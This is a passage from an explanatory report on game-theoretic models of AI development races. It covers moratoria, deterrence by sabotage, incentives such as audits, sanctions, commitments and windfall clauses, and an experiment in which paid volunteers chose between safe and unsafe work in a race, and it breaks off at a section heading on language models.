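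The moratorium in the model is milder than the word suggests. If both states pause, one of them still wins safely, with the same probability as in a race. The calculation therefore supports slow, careful development more directly than it supports a ban. A permanent ban would deny both states the prize, so whether they would accept one depends on a payoff the model doesn't include.

If a racing winner had a 30% chance of losing control, rather than the assumed 15%, a joint pause would become attractive at a lower value of C. But a state that paused alone would fall further behind, because in the model taking more risk also makes a state faster. Equal states could pause together once C reached about 0.6, though they would be certain to do so only above 21. More dangerous AI could therefore make trust between governments matter more.

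### Why the two models reach different results

In Root's first game, states can slow down their rival, while in the model by Roussel and colleagues a state can only slow itself. Root also begins without a shared catastrophe, so cooperation offers only more growth. Roussel and colleagues include a shared catastrophe from the start and allow it to be much worse than losing the race.

The models give more similar results when their assumptions match. If C is 0 in the moratorium model, two equal states race, just as Root's states choose sabotage. When Root adds accumulating shared risk, cooperation becomes possible, as it does in the moratorium model when C rises. The main disagreement is therefore about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, and whether governments believe it would be that bad.

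Roussel and colleagues think this belief is growing. They cite open letters by AI researchers, polls in which many Americans worried about AI, and the international safety summits and institutes that followed. These show that more people take the danger seriously, but they are weaker evidence that any government thinks disaster is several times worse than defeat, as the model requires. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

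Sabotage could also upset a moratorium that the model predicts would last. At a C of 5 and a lead of 0.2, both states pause. If the laggard could erase the lead with a cyberattack, a race would become possible again at the same C. Roussel and colleagues leave out sabotage and treat the race as a single decision, so a state can't respond if its rival cheats. They say the model could be extended to include more than two states and competition within governments. They expect extra competitors to make a moratorium harder and uncertainty about who is ahead to make it easier. Elections may matter too, because a president with a four-year term could prefer a quick lead to protection from a later disaster.

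### When safer technology leads to faster racing

States can also respond to safety research by taking risks they previously avoided. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe call this risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they find that if states are not using the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version safer may help less than expected or even increase overall risk.

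To see how, suppose a state can deploy a powerful AI system or a cautious one. The powerful system has a probability d of causing a disaster, and otherwise it gives the state an 80% chance of winning. The cautious system has a 5% chance of disaster, and otherwise a 50% chance of winning. The state loses 100 in a disaster and 60 if its rival wins. Its expected losses are

powerful system: 100d + 12(1 − d)

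cautious system: 5 + 28.5 = 33.5.

The state prefers the powerful system if d, that system's risk, is below about 24%. If d is 30%, the state uses the cautious one, which has a 5% risk. If researchers then halve d to 15%, the state switches to the powerful system and the risk triples. The research makes the world safer only if it brings d below 5%.

If d starts at 20%, however, the state already uses the powerful system, so making that system safer always lowers the risk. Less enmity lowers the value of d at which the state switches. If the harm from losing to the rival were only 20, the state would stay with the cautious system until d fell below about 11%.

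Making the cautious system more capable can instead lower the risk. Suppose d is 20% and the penalty for losing is still 60. If researchers raise the cautious system's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the state prefers it to the powerful one, and the risk falls from 20% to 5%. Governments that fund safety research therefore need to consider which system the research will make more attractive, as well as how much safer it makes a given system. The example holds the rival's choice fixed, but a rival that responded by deploying a more dangerous system could undo some of the gain.

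### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Sabotage is the bad outcome in Root's model, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of it could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project.

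According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China were close to superintelligence, and China or Russia could make the same threat if the United States were close. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate. It also recommends that they build data centers far from cities, which would reduce civilian deaths in an attack, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to make a mistaken attack on a harmless project less likely.

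Deterrence works only if each state believes that its rival will sabotage it if it makes a bid for dominance, and won't if it sticks to ordinary AI development. Root's one-shot game rules out the second belief, because sabotage is each state's best choice there whatever the other does. A state that will be sabotaged anyway has no reason to hold back. Deterrence therefore requires sabotage to be worthwhile against a bid for dominance but not against ordinary AI development.

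The strongest objection is that attacking a rival's program may never be worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop it, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to prevent an activity that looked harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives.

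Timing makes the problem worse, because a rival's project may fail without any attack early on and may be too well protected or too advanced to stop later. Suppose that as the project advances, its chance of succeeding without an attack, p, rises, and the chance that sabotage would stop it is 1 − p. If a state would lose 100 from the rival's success, the expected benefit of an attack is 100 × p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25. If an attack has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war in which the state would lose 1,000, the expected loss is 50, and the state never attacks. At a 2% chance of war, the expected loss is 20, and attacking makes sense only while p is between about 28% and 72%, a period the state would have to recognise while it was happening.

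Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack may therefore be too weak to deter a race early on but still lead to war near the end. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. That approach doesn't need a believable threat, but each state would need some other reason to trust its rival's restraint.

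### The Manhattan Trap and the case for a lead

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. A government that races assumes that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage and that its rivals know this. But rivals who know this may go to war to prevent that advantage. And a system powerful enough to defeat any army could also be impossible for its own developers to control, especially if they hurried.

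How far this argument applies depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose a state values winning at 50, domination by its rival at −60, disaster (war or loss of control) at −100 and joint restraint at 0. Racing alone is then better for it than joint restraint only if the chance of disaster is below one third. If that chance is 40% and two racing states are equally likely to win, the payoffs are as follows.

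| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −76 |
| State races | −10 | −43 |

Racing is now worse than joint restraint even for a state that races alone, as Katzke and Futerman claim. But the best reply to a racing rival is still to race, which makes this a stag hunt. A state needs to be about 77% sure that its rival will hold back before it holds back too. The strongest objection to the Manhattan Trap is therefore that a race can be self-defeating and still happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to explain why officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

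Another objection is that superintelligence, or AGI before it, may give a smaller advantage than the argument assumes. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that might sometimes be unworkable. A smaller advantage would give a rival less reason to start a war, which weakens the Manhattan Trap argument, but it would also give states less reason to race.

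The best-known case for staying ahead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. In his view, the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that racing without safety measures brings security. It traces the claim's appeal to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who thought that a large imbalance of power prevents war because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

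The moratorium model partly supports Aschenbrenner. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can pause while the laggard races and still win 82% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 2.7%, compared with 15% if both race. But the leader has to get that far ahead first. Two equal states that think a disaster would be no worse than a rival's victory will both race, and each will try to keep the other from gaining such a lead.

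The leader also has to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would, and add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power within the United States. They also question whether China would wait. In the moratorium model, a laggard that expects to lose can only race or pause, but a real laggard might decide that its best chance was to attack before the leader finished.

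## Which incentives make safe cooperation more likely?

Suppose a developer gains 1 point by racing instead of working safely, and inspectors catch it 40% of the time. A penalty of F then costs a racer 0.4F on average, so racing stops paying only when F is above 1/0.4, or 2.5. In general, if g is the gain from racing and q is the chance that inspectors notice, the penalty must satisfy

F > g/q.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a company gains 1 point by racing, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch 40% of racers, a penalty just above 2.5 points makes safety the better choice for both companies. If they catch only 5%, the penalty must exceed 20. If they catch 40% but also wrongly punish 10% of safe developers, choosing safety lowers the chance of a penalty by only 30 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about 3.3.

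A smaller penalty can still help in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a company had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would be safe. An expected penalty of half a point for racing lowers that threshold to one third.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, assumes that an audit catches 80% of violations. To reach an overall detection rate of 40%, a regulator would have to audit half the developers in each period. Young also gives an upper limit on the probability that a developer cheats,

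1/(1 + fξτ),

where f is how often audits take place, ξ is the severity of the penalty and τ is the time until the next agreed milestone in AI development. As in the simpler calculation, doubling the audits does as much good as doubling the penalty. But the gain from cheating doesn't appear in this formula, so the limit would stay the same if the prize grew a hundredfold. Young supports it with an intuition, not a full proof, and F > g/q is the safer guide.

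Young imagines a consortium whose members register their plans before each large training run and share their models. A member that departed from its plan would lose access to the shared models within 72 hours. This penalty is quick and doesn't require a court, but it is weakest against a company that is about to win and no longer needs the others' work.

Other incentives change different parts of the calculation, and each depends on someone being able to see something.

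| Incentive | What it changes | What someone must see | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with penalties | The chance of being caught | Training runs and safety tests | A regulator or consortium |
| Sanctions and rewards between developers | The gain from racing | A rival's recent conduct | The rivals |
| Binding commitments | Confidence that others will comply | Who promised and who cheated | The other party or an institution |
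| Sharing the winner's profits | The loss from being second | The winner's true profits | Courts |
| Sharing technology for restraint | The loss from being second | The laggard's research and the leader's discoveries | Each side, by threatening to race |
| A fee on cooperation | The gain from speeding up together | The deals and how the fee is spent | An intermediary |
| Liability | The gain from racing | The harm and its cause | Courts |

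### Slowing careless rivals and helping careful ones

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let developers punish or reward each other. They add two strategies to their model of a short race, in which a safe developer moves one step a round and an unsafe one moves s steps. A sanctioning developer always works safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. A rewarding developer also works safely, but speeds up a rival that worked safely too. Each gives up some of its own speed to do this. In practice, a company might report a rival's misconduct or refuse to collaborate with it, and might share staff or knowledge with a careful rival.

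Suppose a sanction costs both sides the same amount of speed, a. In a race of many rounds, sanctioning has the edge over unsafe work when the risk of disaster, p, satisfies

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a), for a up to s.

If a reward costs the giver a and speeds up the receiver by h, rewarding has the edge when

p > 1 − (1 + h − a)/(3s).

When s is 1.5, copying works against the developers' joint interest at risks between 33% and 78%. The table shows how far into this dilemma zone each incentive works.

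| Incentive | Speed the giver loses | Effect on the rival's speed | Giver has the edge above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Sanction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 71% |
| Sanction | 1 | −1 | 60% |
| Sanction | 1.5 | −1.5 | 33% |
| Reward | 0.5 | +0.5 | 78% |
| Reward | 0.5 | +1.5 | 56% |
| Reward | 0.5 | +2.5 | 33% |

A sanction can work even if the developer that imposes it loses the race. When the sanction slows both developers by one step a round, the sanctioning developer stops completely and its unsafe rival continues at half a step a round. The rival still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67, so its prize is worth about 50 a round instead of 150. A reward doesn't hurt unsafe developers but makes pairs of careful developers faster, so the receiver must gain more speed than the giver loses.

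Rewarding and sanctioning both suffer from free riders. A developer that works safely but never rewards others can still accept their help, so it always does better than one that gives rewards. Rewarding developers therefore stay rare, though they can displace unsafe developers and help ordinary safe ones spread. Sanctioning developers earn the same as ordinary safe ones while everyone is safe, so sanctioning can die out by chance, after which unsafe work returns.

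Effective sanctions can also suppress risk-taking that would benefit the developers. If a sanction slows the careful developer by only 0.3 and its unsafe rival by 1, the careful developer moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The careful developer then wins and earns about 70 a round, compared with 50 against another careful developer. At a 10% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each, but an unsafe developer earns almost nothing against one that sanctions. Sanctioning therefore spreads, and everyone's earnings fall from 67.5 to 50. Sanctioning would spread even if unsafe work carried no risk.

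Rewards avoid this problem because, when risk is low, unsafe developers soon replace the safe ones that benefit from rewards. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduced unsafe work at least as well as rewards, except when rewards were costly to give but helped the receiver much more. Neither this advice nor the model's earlier results account for harm to the public.

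The model also assumes that only careful developers impose sanctions, and only on unsafe ones. A real company gains by slowing any rival, so it could falsely accuse a careful one of misconduct or disguise sabotage as a sanction. An independent body that checked each accusation would reduce this danger, but it would need funding and access to the companies' work.

### Promises with a penalty

A regulator can avoid punishing useful risks if it punishes only developers that promised to be safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add such promises to the same model. Before a race, each of the two developers can offer to commit to working safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Its rival or an institution such as the European Union then punishes a developer that breaks the commitment,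 but a developer that refuses to commit can work unsafely without punishment.

Developers' choice of whether to sign an agreement can replace the regulator's estimate of the risk. With s at 1.5, two developers that keep an agreement each earn 50 a round, less any cost of making it. Two that don't sign work unsafely and each earn 75(1 − p). If joining costs nothing, they gain from an agreement when p is above 33%, the same threshold at which the dilemma zone begins.

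The penalty is still necessary because, at a risk of 60%, a developer that signs an agreement and breaks it earns 60 a round against an honest partner, compared with 50 if it complies. If the partner responds with a sanction that slows each of them by 1 unit, the cheater earns only about 20.

Han and colleagues report that commitments backed by penalties, whether from rivals or an institution, led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race they considered. In the dilemma zone, these commitments improved safety much more than punishment alone did. When rivals do the punishing, some developers free ride by signing and behaving safely but leaving the burden of punishing cheats to others. An institution can punish cheats instead if it can detect violations.

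The scheme works less well for the public than for the two developers. If they refuse to sign, their refusal shows only that haste benefits them. In the earlier case where outsiders' losses from a disaster are nine times the value of the prize, society would want developers to work safely once the risk reaches about 3%, but developers would have no reason to sign below 33%. A law could require them to sign above a certain risk, but the regulator would then need the risk estimate that voluntary commitments were meant to make unnecessary.

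### Making defeat less costly

Developers also have less reason to race if the losers still get something. The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes the clause, joint safety testing and shared benchmarks among arrangements that could make AI development less like an arms race.

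The effect depends on who receives the money. In Tan's model, two actors decide whether to deploy AGI first. If deployment costs 10 and the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, each actor prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5. The table shows how that threshold changes when the winner gives away part of its prize.

| Share the winner gives away | Threshold if the rival receives it | Threshold if the public receives it |
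|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 20.8 |

Requiring the winner to share its gains with the rival weakens the incentive to race, because it both lowers the reward for winning and raises the payoff from losing. A clause that benefits the public instead may be fairer, but it does less to slow this race. Splitting the gains equally between the rivals goes too far, because the leader alone would pay the cost of deployment. Each would rather wait for the other to deploy, however safe and valuable the AGI was.

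Sharing profits also lowers enmity, as defined in Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the rivals are competing for money. Enmity is 1 when the loser gets nothing. If the loser gets 40% of the profits and the winner keeps 60%, losing is worth two thirds as much as winning, so enmity falls to one third. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 1.5, this lowers the risk of disaster from 52% to about 21%. A share of the profits would not reassure a government that fears losing its security.

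Gan shows how strongly the size of the prize can affect speed. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each also has a stake that it keeps whoever wins, unless there is a catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, the laboratory requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. Under a shared rule that served the laboratories' joint interests, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay. Most of the difference comes from the last term, which represents the incentive to take the prize from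 a rival.

| Change | Share of computing power spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Prize falls to a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 49% |
| Prize rises to three quarters | 95% | 81% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 49% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 6% |

A windfall clause would be like the second row if it moved half the prize into the stakes that all three laboratories keep. Easier switching between AI products could have an effect like that of the fourth row, because customers could leave an early winner for a better model.

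By comparison, a pledge from one laboratory achieves little. If one cuts the share of its computing power spent on research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. More safety work also helps, but the laboratories respond by racing faster. If each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing laboratories would spend all of the remaining 75% on research, and the risk would be about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted audits but no restriction on pace.

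In the same model, if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish after a delay and keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

As before, these numbers describe a scenario. Gan chooses κ so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. No value of κ would produce that share if the race to AI that surpasses human scientists took less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%.

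A windfall clause would also have to remain binding until the windfall arrived. A company gives up little by signing while enormous profits seem unlikely, and it can later spend the profits, move them to another firm or renegotiate. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped shareholders' returns, but its restructuring removed the cap. To enforce the clause, a court would have to establish the true profits and collect from a company that was by then the richest in the world.

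### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer a rival knowledge in exchange for staying out of the race. A preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, models a leading state and a lagging one that make basic AI discoveries on the way to a decisive breakthrough. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. Under the proposed deal, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race.

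Under the deal, the laggard gives up research and gets new technology without paying to develop it, while the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Each state that does research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both, so having one researcher instead of two halves the expected number of accidents. However, the deal doesn't make the leader slow down or take more care, and the model leaves out how much either state spends on safety.

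A laggard that is far enough behind will stop even without a deal if basic discoveries bring small benefits. If the benefits are larger, the laggard keeps going however far behind it is, and a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager work out one such case, measuring the gap in discoveries.

| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
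| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three ahead will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to share. In this example, defeat means a loss of 4 in every period after the breakthrough. If that loss falls to 1, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier, although they make restraint harder in most of the models described so far.

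Sharing technology is a more reliable way for a leader to keep a laggard from racing than paying it cash. Sharing keeps the gap between them constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race and the leader still has a reason to keep its word. If the leader pays a lump sum instead, the laggard can take the money and resume the race. With regular payments, the gap keeps growing while the laggard does no research. Suppose the leader would stop paying at a gap of 5, when the laggard could no longer catch up. At a gap of 4, the laggard expects the payments to end soon and prefers to race while it still can. The leader expects this, so it won't pay at 4 either, and the same reasoning applies at 3 and 2.

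The deal can sometimes survive without full monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would reveal it. For some parameter values, the cost of research and the danger of an accident outweigh the laggard's chance of winning. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them one at a time on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse if the leader goes a long time without a discovery, because it runs out of discoveries to share and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

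Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty may not be the only reason, since security guarantees from allies also discouraged some countries. There is also evidence that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to pursue weapons, though countries that sign the treaty are less likely to start a weapons program.

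A workable deal on AI would need a clear line between the technology that the leader shares and the technology that the laggard gives up. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material, but a method that makes an AI system better at programming could both serve industry and help build the breakthrough system. By sharing such a method, the leader might help the laggard build the system it had agreed to give up.

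### A fee on cooperation

Cooperation between developers is not always safer. If two companies pool chips, data and discoveries, both may be ready to deploy sooner, with less time for safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges such deals for a fee and spends the money on alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. A Pigouvian fee, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they cause to others.

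The fee is

λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

The first part is how much safer an AI becomes after a little more waiting, where λ is the rate of safety learning and τ is the time spent learning. D is the damage from a disaster. The last part is the time the deal saves, counted for both companies, where k is the factor by which the deal raises the value of their AI and μ is how fast that value was already growing.

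Suppose two companies each have an AI worth 100 and growing in value at 50% a year, and a deal makes each AI worth 5% more. Each company is then ready to deploy about 0.1 years sooner. If λ is 0.2 a year, τ is five years and D is 100, an extra year of waiting would make an AI safer by about 7.4 percentage points. The fee for deploying a combined 0.2 years sooner is therefore 0.074 × 100 × 0.2, or about 1.5. The companies gain 10 from the deal, so they can pay the fee and still profit. Without the fee, they would keep all 10 and leave everyone else with a higher expected loss.

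Joining is voluntary, which matters because no authority could force every company and country to pay. Kapelko assumes that companies find it hard to identify useful partners, agree on rights and check compliance. The intermediary handles these tasks, and companies use it as long as its fee is lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves.

Two companies that have met through the intermediary could make their next deal directly. In the example, each would save half the fee, or about 0.75. If the intermediary then excluded them, each would lose 4.25 on every future deal. With one deal a year and a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to about 38, far more than the fee saved. But this calculation assumes that exclusion would end all gains from future deals. Two companies that have learned to work together could keep many of those gains, which would make the threat of exclusion much weaker.

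The fee also fails when the danger is greatest. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the fee would be about 15, more than the 10 the companies gain. They would not make a deal through the intermediary, so the fee would prevent the extra speed but raise nothing for research. If they could arrange a deal themselves for less than 10, they would speed up without paying the fee.

The research funded by the fees must also improve safety more than it speeds up AI. Some alignment research makes systems more capable, and Kapelko finds that if this spillover exceeds a critical share, extra deals can't make up for the damage. A stricter version of the calculation accounts for the time it takes to build up safety knowledge. In that version, if the funded research speeds up AI at all, a large enough volume of deals does more harm than good.

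Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability, and publish every grant so that members could check. There is no agreed way to judge this for some important research, such as work on what happens inside AI models. The companies that funded the intermediary would also help govern it, and they would have a commercial reason to favor projects that improved their products.

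### Liability for harm

Liability law makes a company pay for damage after it happens. It doesn't require a regulator to watch every training run, and it can cover harms that nobody thought to prohibit. But a court must be able to trace the damage to a company. That may be impossible when the harm comes from many systems at once, and Askell and colleagues give reduced trust in online information as an example. They also noted in 2019 that it was unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system injured a member of the public.

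The largest harms create another problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safety measure costs 20 and reduces the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%. If the disaster would cause 1,000 in damage, the measure prevents an expected loss of 50, so it is worth the cost. But a company with assets of 100 can lose at most 100, so the measure reduces its own expected loss by only 5, and it does better by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate accidents, since an insurer might demand precautions before offering cover, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer too.

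Liability may also come too late. Askell and colleagues argue that if AI advances in a sudden leap, a company could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could respond. In that case, they consider rules that apply before release more promising. Penalties for skipping a required test can also work in time, because a regulator can impose them before any disaster occurs, while the company can still pay.

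### When rivals may agree

Some of these schemes require competitors to make agreements, which antitrust law restricts. As Askell and colleagues explain, the law prohibits collusion such as price fixing and protects competition that benefits consumers. Competition that makes companies neglect safety can harm the public, so an agreement to maintain safety tests may serve the law's purpose. An agreement to delay better products is harder to judge, because companies could also use it to protect their profits from a new competitor.

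Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and work on standards. The authorities weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A common limit on research would slow the arrival of better models but leave more computing power for serving customers with existing ones. Gan's model has no prices or demand, so Gan does not claim that customers would gain overall. The analysis supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

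Competition authorities would need to see what companies had agreed and why a less restrictive agreement wouldn't be enough. A promise to run the same safety test is easier to defend than a promise to release no new model for a year, although the year's pause may do more to slow a race. Authorities would look especially closely at Kapelko's intermediary, because it would encourage leading competitors to share chips, data and discoveries while helping to decide which of them could take part.

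Careful companies may avoid even useful agreements if competition law is unclear, but if an exemption is too broad, companies may describe an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. A government could avoid part of the problem by setting the same limit for every developer itself, so that companies would not need to agree with each other, though the limit would not bind developers in other countries.

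## Do people and AI systems play these races as the theory predicts?

In the models described so far, actors either work out their best reply or copy whoever earns more. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave by paying volunteers to race each other in a game, and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They and ten other researchers then had language models play the same game. Role-playing exercises, in which people act as presidents and chief executives, cover much that the game leaves out, such as treaties, spying and war.

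### A race for two pounds

Two volunteers play against each other as companies. In every round, both choose safe or unsafe work at the same time. Safe work moves a player 1 step forward and unsafe work 1.5 steps. Players also earn points each round. They get 1 each if both choose safe work and 2 each if both choose unsafe work. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player gets 0.6. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie split them.

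Unsafe work builds up a private risk of a setback, in which the player loses everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player worked unsafely. With a maximum of 60%, a player who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. Domingos and Han compared maximums of 10%, 60% and 90%.

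The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices and luck. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

Two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points before allowing for setbacks. The table compares what people did from the second round on with these payoffs and with the copying model's predictions, as *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs them.

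| Maximum risk | Both always safe: each expects | Both always unsafe: each expects | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 2% | 56% |

At 60%, the model predicts unsafe work even though two safe players would do better. This is because, in a nine-round race, opening with one unsafe move carries a risk of less than 7% and wins the whole prize against a player who is always safe.

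People were more careful than predicted at 10% and 60%, and much less careful at 90%. Domingos and Han can bring their model closer to these averages by making copying almost random. With β at 0.01, a player who earns 50 points less than another copies that player only 62% of the time. The better fit is weak evidence that people learn by copying, because each volunteer played only one race and never saw the results of other pairs.

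### Rivals mattered more than a taste for risk

Before the race, each volunteer chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. If people raced according to their attitudes to risk alone, those who picked riskier gambles would work unsafely more often. Everyone would also be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a rival's last move would not affect their choices.

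Domingos and Han registered the predictions about gambles and risk levels before collecting data, and the results supported neither. The shares of unsafe choices at the 60% and 90% risk levels differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The correlation between a person's gamble and their share of unsafe choices was practically zero (−0.015). However, a single gamble for at most £1.40 is a crude measure of attitudes to risk, so these attitudes could still matter among people who run companies.

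The researchers added the 10% condition later, after seeing that many volunteers began with unsafe choices and then responded to their rivals. Unsafe choices were about a third of a standard deviation more common in this condition than in the other two. But the conditions ran on different dates and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% condition and 23% in the 60% condition. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk has no significant effect of its own after the first round.

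The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just worked unsafely, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe work to about 70%. Players were also more likely to work safely after their rival had done so. This fits the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model that a firm can expect its rival to match its restraint or its haste.

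The evidence for this is suggestive, because Domingos and Han found the pattern in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had failed. Each choice also depends on what happened earlier in the race, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a single move. An experiment could isolate it by having a computer play the rival and choose some of its moves at random.

### Does falling behind make people careless?

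The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, the link between a player's position and risk-taking depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table, calculated from the paper's coefficients, shows how the odds of an unsafe choice change with each extra step a player is ahead.

| Previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
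|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After a round of mutual safety, players who were behind took more risk. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead tended to take more risk. One reason may be that unsafe work is faster, so people who favor it tend to be ahead. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't assign the lead at random.

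The rules also give a player who expects to lose a good reason to be careless, since unsafe work earns extra points and only winners can suffer a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player is always unsafe. A rival that starts safely and then copies this player finishes half a step behind and expects 16.6 points, while the winner expects 11.8. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, as a shared disaster would, the loser would expect only about 1.7. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people behave when a rival's failure would harm them too.

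Every volunteer faced a rival and a prize, so the study can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure on AI developers, which may be good advice, but they varied only the risk. The players could see every move their rival had made, which real developers can't, and they couldn't talk or make promises. The experiment can show that many people match a rival's conduct even in an anonymous game for £2, but not whether a company's board would do so with billions of dollars and other people's safety at stake.

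### Language models in the same race

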